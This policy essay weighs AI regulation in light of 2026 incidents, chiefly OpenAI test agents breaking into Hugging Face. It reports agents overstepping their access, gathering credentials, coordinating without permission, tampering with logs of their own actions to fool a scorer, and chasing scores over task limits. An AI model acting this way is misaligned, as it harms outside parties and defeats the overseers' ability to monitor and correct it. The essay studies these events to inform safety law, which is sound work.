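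**Pursuit of a score** is the explanation that best fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents had already found the required answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, because it might reject answers obtained that way. Early press accounts said instead that they were looking for the answers.

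Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in task solutions or other agents' attempts. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few refrained. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, though almost always to fool the scorer rather than people.

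The explanation that the systems had **goals of their own** has the least support. Anthropic found no sign of such goals in its three incidents, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The most troubling evidence is that some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Some risked failing their tasks so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. The group was also still trying to get passing scores, so hidden goals aren't needed to explain its behaviour.

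Other evidence also supports this explanation. Anthropic has published case studies of what it calls agentic misalignment in models from several companies, where a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions. Examples include a model protecting another model and a model steering a human colleague. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of them involved deception as well as overreach. But a model can deceive someone to get a better score, so deception alone doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own.

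**Human negligence**, at least in the everyday sense of carelessness, made the Hugging Face attack possible. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI also hadn't switched on its existing monitoring for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

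The published findings therefore suggest that score-seeking and carelessness explain the Hugging Face case, and that a badly configured test explains most of what Anthropic's models did. Too little is public about the Medicare case to be sure, but an agent that keeps trying to get an answer after being refused also looks like score-seeking.

These findings come largely from the companies, which would rather admit to a faulty test than to an uncontrollable product. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises and relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement also excluded three questions that matter a great deal for extreme risk: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done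 something worse in other circumstances.

### What each explanation means for regulation

| Explanation | Rules that would help |
|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests | Security standards for test environments, including those that contractors run |
| Pursuit of a score | Checks on how a model completes tasks, and on whether it stops when a task is impossible |
| Goals of the system's own | Limits on training or using more capable models until developers can detect and remove such goals |
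| Human negligence | Duties to monitor tests and act on warnings, with liability for careless testing |

A legislator could use the published findings alone to justify the measures in every row except the one on the system's own goals. The limits in that row would cost far more than the other measures, so she would need better evidence to impose them.

All the incidents took place in companies' own tests. A law that applied only from a model's release would not have covered them, and one that only required more testing could have made such accidents more common. A law that requires testing therefore also needs to require that the tests be run safely.

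### How the arguments look now

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that engineering can do a lot to reduce misbehaviour. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses for public ChatGPT, its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. But the number of agents is also growing, which can offset such gains. Suppose that one run in 1,000 goes wrong and a company makes 50,000 runs a year, which gives 50 incidents a year. A hundredfold improvement would cut that to one incident every two years, but if the company increased its runs to 5 million a year, it would again have 50 incidents a year.

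Their claim about proving reliability was less accurate. They assumed that a system would show its faults in settings where faults do little harm. In July the faults appeared in a test, as they had expected, but the agents left the test and harmed another company. This happened without anyone first having to trust the models with anything important. OpenAI offers one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public, though it had turned off some of the model's safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

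The prediction that score-chasing agents would be more ineffective than dangerous was half right, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both. The attack gained them nothing, since it was meant to deal with a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't perform.

A model can collect passwords and take over servers without wanting power, if they look useful for its task. That should worry people who find score-seeking more reassuring than hidden goals. The main argument for extreme risk has always included this possibility, since the AI in the standard thought experiment destroys humanity because somebody asked it to make paperclips.

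Still, the incidents fell far short of a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, where there is no clear way to regain control. OpenAI stopped the runs, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI says only that its models' abilities now make loss-of-control incidents possible.

How much the incidents should change an estimate of extreme risk depends on how likely they would have been without that risk. Suppose a legislator initially puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 1 per cent, and thinks that break-ins like these were 90 per cent likely by 2026 if the danger is real. Her estimate should rise to just under 2 per cent if she thinks they were 45 per cent likely even without the danger, and to about 8 per cent if she thinks they were only 10 per cent likely without it.

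Narayanan and Kapoor treat score-seeking as an ordinary flaw of reinforcement learning, so they would have expected some incidents anyway and should change their minds only a little. Tokson would probably change his mind more, because the incidents support the misalignment step in his argument.

### A different kind of harm

Chatbots have also been accused of harming the people who use them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product.

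The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in court and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

These cases are much weaker evidence of extreme risk than the break-ins, because a chatbot can harm a vulnerable teenager without being able to escape anyone's control. They are stronger evidence for regulating now, because the victims were children using a product on general sale and the alleged harm was death. Lawsuits can work here because the family can sue and the company can pay, but they come after the child has died. California passed a law in 2025 requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

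### Do small incidents lead to good law?

People who call the 2026 incidents a warning hope that governments will act on it before something worse happens. American drug law is the classic example of a government acting on such a warning. In 1937 a liquid medicine fatally poisoned more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

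That law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay approval of thalidomide in 1960. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved it. The United States had only about 17 known cases, mostly from samples the manufacturer had given doctors.

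Congress reacted to this near miss with the drug amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, get patients' consent for trials, and report side effects. The FDA also had to approve each drug, whereas previously a company could start selling one if the agency didn't object in time.

But the most famous of these requirements, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the accident. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of its prices, and his bill was struggling until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962 and the scandal helped it pass. The requirement has lasted, although Peltzman blamed it for deterring new drugs.

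The history suggests that an accident affects the timing of a law more than its content. Legislators who want good law after an AI accident should therefore have a good bill ready before it happens, or an existing law they can extend, as the EU had when it banned tools for making sexual deepfakes.

The response to the agent incidents has been slower. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether Australian law is suited to such capable AI. The government's own conduct is also in question. Its systems failed to detect the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra.

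The US FRONTIER Act dates from the same month as the Hugging Face attack, but the attack can't have inspired it, because its sponsors had published a draft in June. The bill had not become law by early December. The ban on superintelligence that Ansari wants would make most sense if the models had been pursuing their own goals, but that explanation has the least evidence.

The thalidomide scandal spurred legislation partly because voters had seen photographs of the injured children. The 2026 incidents involve harms such as stolen passwords, which can't be photographed. These incidents may be too small to produce a law, and if a larger accident does produce one, legislators might write it in a panic.

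### What would strengthen or weaken the inference

Incident counts are a poor guide to whether models are becoming more dangerous. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 incidents of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. The number rose 4.9-fold in six months. The rate per hour of use would have roughly halved if use of AI agents grew tenfold over that period, but more than doubled if use only doubled. People may also have become more eager to post about misbehaving AI.

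Anthropic's review at least gives the total number of runs examined. It found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate depends on both how often a test had a live connection and how often a model misused one. If only 600 of the runs could have reached the outside world, the models would have misused the connection in one of every 100 such runs.

The most useful figure would be the number of serious incidents per million hours of use, recorded separately for each generation of models with the same safeguards in place. Misbehaviour would be considerably stronger evidence of extreme risk if this rate rose with capability, and weaker evidence if it fell steadily, unless the remaining incidents were becoming much more severe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a start towards the access needed to measure this, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI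 all took part in its pilot study of the risks from agents inside their companies.

Developers could also give each new model the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and count how often it tries to escape. They would have to keep the amount of reasoning the same, because OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks the longer they worked on a problem. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop by itself, which is encouraging, but the three models faced different situations. A developer would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to be 95 per cent sure that a new model goes wrong less than once in 23,500 runs.

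Some observations would matter more than how often models misbehave. It would be much more alarming if a model hid its actions from people when no score was at stake, or kept trying to regain access after its developer had ended the task. It would be reassuring if training a model to stop when it faces one kind of impossible task also made it stop when it faces kinds it had never seen. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop at impossible tasks, and outside researchers could check whether the training works.

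## Which rules make sense on more than one view

The third premise of the case for early regulation, that rules for present harms also reduce extreme risk, is true of only some rules. Sealed and monitored test environments would probably have prevented most of the break-ins of 2026, but they would not help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a faked nude picture of her.

The ratings in this table are judgements that assume competent drafting and enforcement. The cost column covers what society would lose from each rule if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

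| Measure | Effect on deepfakes | Effect on bots | Effect on misbehaviour | Effect on extreme risk | Cost if extreme risk is nil | Ease of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelling | Small | Small | None | Almost none | Low, higher for text | Easy |
| Takedown duties | Large for intimate images | Small | None | Almost none | Low, plus wrongful removals | Easy |
| Bot disclosure | None | Small | None | Almost none | Low | Easy |
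| Incident reporting | Small | Some | Large | Some | Low | Easy |
| Developer transparency | Small | Small | Some | Some | Low | Easy |
| Whistleblower protection | Small | Small | Some | Some | Very low | Easy |
| Independent audits | Almost none | Almost none | Some | Some | Moderate | Moderate |
| Pre-release testing | Some | Small | Some | Some, perhaps large | Moderate | Moderate |
| Liability | Some | Small | Some | Small | Moderate | Hard |
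| Licensing | Small | Small | Some | Perhaps large | High | Hard |
| Limits on open weights | Some | Some | Small | Disputed, even in direction | High | Easy |

### Rules about content

The worst offenders avoid labels and ignore bot disclosure laws. Takedown duties work better for intimate images, but not for bots, because the people bots target seldom know to complain. None of these rules affects model misbehaviour. When a model breaks into a computer system, there is no video to label or remove and no fake account to disclose. The main harms from these rules are wrongful removals and, when text is marked, false accusations of cheating.

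Legislators could repeal any of these rules without much disruption, but a government couldn't use them to find out what a new model can do. Small harms may be linked to extreme risk if they add up, as Kasirzadeh hypothesizes, but nobody has measured this link.

### What the frontier laws require

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and when they release a model, they must report what they tested for. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

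These frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

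New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds but is stricter about incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Anyone may report a suspected incident, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

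Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

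| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is open |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

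Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the source of the Illinois dates, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard because every major developer will operate in them. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Congress could still change these rules. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement.

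### Do those laws help with present harms?

The frontier laws do very little about deepfakes and bots. An auditor checking a company against a framework on catastrophic risk would have no reason to ask whether its model generates fake nude images of women on request. The $25 million deepfake fraud against Arup would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold.

Even the attack on Hugging Face might not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI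 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to be required to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach other organisations' security.

Incident reporting therefore deserves its "large" rating only if the definition of an incident includes break-ins and near misses that hurt nobody. It could also help against bot networks if developers had to report the operations they find on their own services. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

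Who sees the reports also matters. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. If the RAISE Act had been in force last summer and had covered the Medicare case, New York would have known by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI told Australia. But the law as described wouldn't have required anyone to tell Australia. Governments could fix this with little added burden by requiring developers to notify victims as well.

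Whistleblower protection imposes almost no burden if there is no danger to report, and it could have mattered in May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. But SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed something odd would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

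Transparency helps outsiders check a company's claims, though SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the law makes developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That is a fair description of what the law covers, but the burden is small for companies of this size, most of which were already publishing something similar.

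Audits cost more, and their value is less certain. Illinois requires an audit of compliance, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, said at the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Auditors do need a standard, but the companies best placed to write one are those being audited. An auditing industry, once it exists, will also have its own reasons to oppose repeal.

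### Testing, liability and licences

Pre-release testing best supports the third premise. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One team with access to a model could therefore study both its use in political persuasion and its ability to help with a virus, though it would need separate tests for each. US federal testing of this kind relies on voluntary agreements, which focus on national security, according to National Law Review.

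Testing before release can delay a useful product that turns out to be harmless, and it comes too late if a model escapes during development.

California is already testing liability in court. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on a new AI statute, which supports the view that existing law is enough. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

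Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its tests. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million. The order would matter much more than the money. If California wins, other developers will have a reason to improve their tests, but liability is still a weak deterrent to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the defendant. Liability is also hard to undo, as the slow recovery of medical implant patenting showed.

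Licensing is the strongest of these tools because a regulator can refuse a licence before training begins. It could greatly reduce extreme risk if officials could recognise a dangerous project from its plans, but nobody has shown that they can. If there were no extreme risk, licensing would mostly protect established companies from competitors, and those companies would then fight its repeal.

### What companies promise

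On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary. AP reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. Its written terms resemble those of the Illinois law, but Illinois can enforce its law. By early December, Congress had not made any of the accord's promises binding.

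Anthropic's policy shows how such promises can change. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new policy makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it also means that the old pledge would have failed in the situations people wanted it for.

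In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws proposed a way around this. They asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They presented the agreement as a supplement to legislation.

SB 53 makes some promises enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A legislature that wants a particular safeguard therefore has to write it into the law.

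### Rules that can change

Laws can adapt in several ways. A trigger imposes a duty when something measurable happens. An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators renew it, and a scheduled review requires someone to reconsider it at fixed intervals.

The American frontier laws use computing power as their main trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. This trigger will become less useful over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold could also miss a smaller model that becomes more capable by spending longer on each problem. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) therefore recommends triggers based on measured abilities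 and patterns of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would scale a developer's obligations to what its system can do, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Expiry dates suit duties whose benefits are uncertain, such as audits, which would have lapsed after three years under the June House draft. They suit agencies less well, because good engineers may not leave a secure job for an office that could close in three years. Expiry dates also let opponents end a rule by blocking the vote to renew it.

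SB 53 requires annual reviews instead of setting an expiry date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether the law still covers the right models and companies. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

### From trigger to duty to review

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $600 million trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. The company then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to train the model to work as an agent. The law counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the company a large frontier developer.

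The company now has to publish a framework, with thresholds that it chooses itself. Suppose it tests how well the model can break into a computer network in a sealed test without help. If the model completes a break-in that would take a skilled person 10 hours, the company promises to run it only on isolated machines with live monitoring. When the model reaches 11 hours, the company must keep its promise or risk the penalty. It has to review the framework at least once a year, and if it raises the threshold to 20 hours, it must publish its reasons.

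A threshold of 10 hours can be only just low enough even if the real danger begins at 40. Suppose the model's ability doubles every four months, the company tests it every six months, and setting up the isolated machines takes another two. If the model passes 10 hours just after a test, eight months go by before the safeguards are ready. By then its ability has doubled twice, to 40 hours.

In general, if danger begins at *D*, ability doubles every *d* months and the longest delay is *L* months, the threshold should be no higher than *D*/2^(*L*/*d*). Monthly tests cut the delay to three months, so the threshold can rise to about 24 hours and the rule affects fewer harmless models. But if ability doubled every two months, the original schedule would need a threshold of 2.5 hours.

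The formula doesn't help if an ability appears suddenly or the test measures the wrong thing. A test of one agent's hacking skill would not have revealed that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents could find one another and organise. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of, and no one can design a trigger for the last kind.

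Under one proposal, some teams would write detailed stories of possible disasters while insurance specialists separately estimated their likelihood and the losses. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The proposal would give regulators more dangers to watch for, although the probabilities would still be guesses.

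### Preparing to notice too late

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". They point out that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year.

The alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", comes from planning under deep uncertainty, and Dutch officials have used it for flood protection. Planners choose measures that would work in many possible futures, agree in advance which signs would make them change the plan, and keep watching for those signs.

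To apply this to AI, Mengesha and colleagues list crises of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. They deliberately vary details such as whether somebody intended the harm. For each crisis, they go through a list of things a government might need to do and ask whether each would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

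They have tried this with only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with no more than two ratings each, so the results are illustrative. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. Twelve had no substitute in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a government with most of them could still fail. Coordination between institutions and with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, including the rule for choosing no-regrets measures. But when the only aim was to stop a crisis outright, the power to restrict a deployed system ranked first.

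This makes a late warning less disastrous, because a government that has already decided who may order a shutdown doesn't have to settle it during the emergency. It doesn't solve the problem, because the method covers what to prepare but not when to act. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that people may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. A law could reduce that danger by naming who decides and keeping the safeguards on while the dispute continues. An adaptive speed limit goes further, because it applies from the start and rises only as evidence comes in.

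### Where the three positions meet

Supporters of all three positions could accept a takedown duty for intimate images, provided that people can appeal against wrongful removals, because the harm is well documented and the case for the rule doesn't depend on a forecast. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection should also be acceptable to all three groups. These measures give the precautionary side an early warning and give opponents of regulation the evidence of harm they ask for before a government restricts anyone.

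Transparency rules for the largest developers are nearly as easy to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena's audience that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. Audits are harder to agree on, though, because someone who wants to hold back new rules can reasonably ask for an auditing standard first. Mandatory testing before release is more divisive still, because it delays everyone to catch a danger that some of them doubt.

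The positions are incompatible on licences and open weights. On the precautionary view, a ban on publishing weights prevents an irreversible mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it makes everyone depend on the same few models. It would also leave most safety research to the companies that own those models, since only their staff could examine them in depth.

A threshold doesn't remove this conflict, because each side would want a different one. A temporary limit has the advantage of being reversible, but that matters less if developers elsewhere publish something similar within months. A limit in one country would then cause only a short delay, which is worth having only if hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers use the time to improve their defences.

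Better evidence could reduce the disagreement. Researchers could give one group of volunteers an open model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The precautionary side would have less reason to restrict that release if the model added almost nothing, while people who distrust forecasts would have a measured danger to consider if it helped a great deal.
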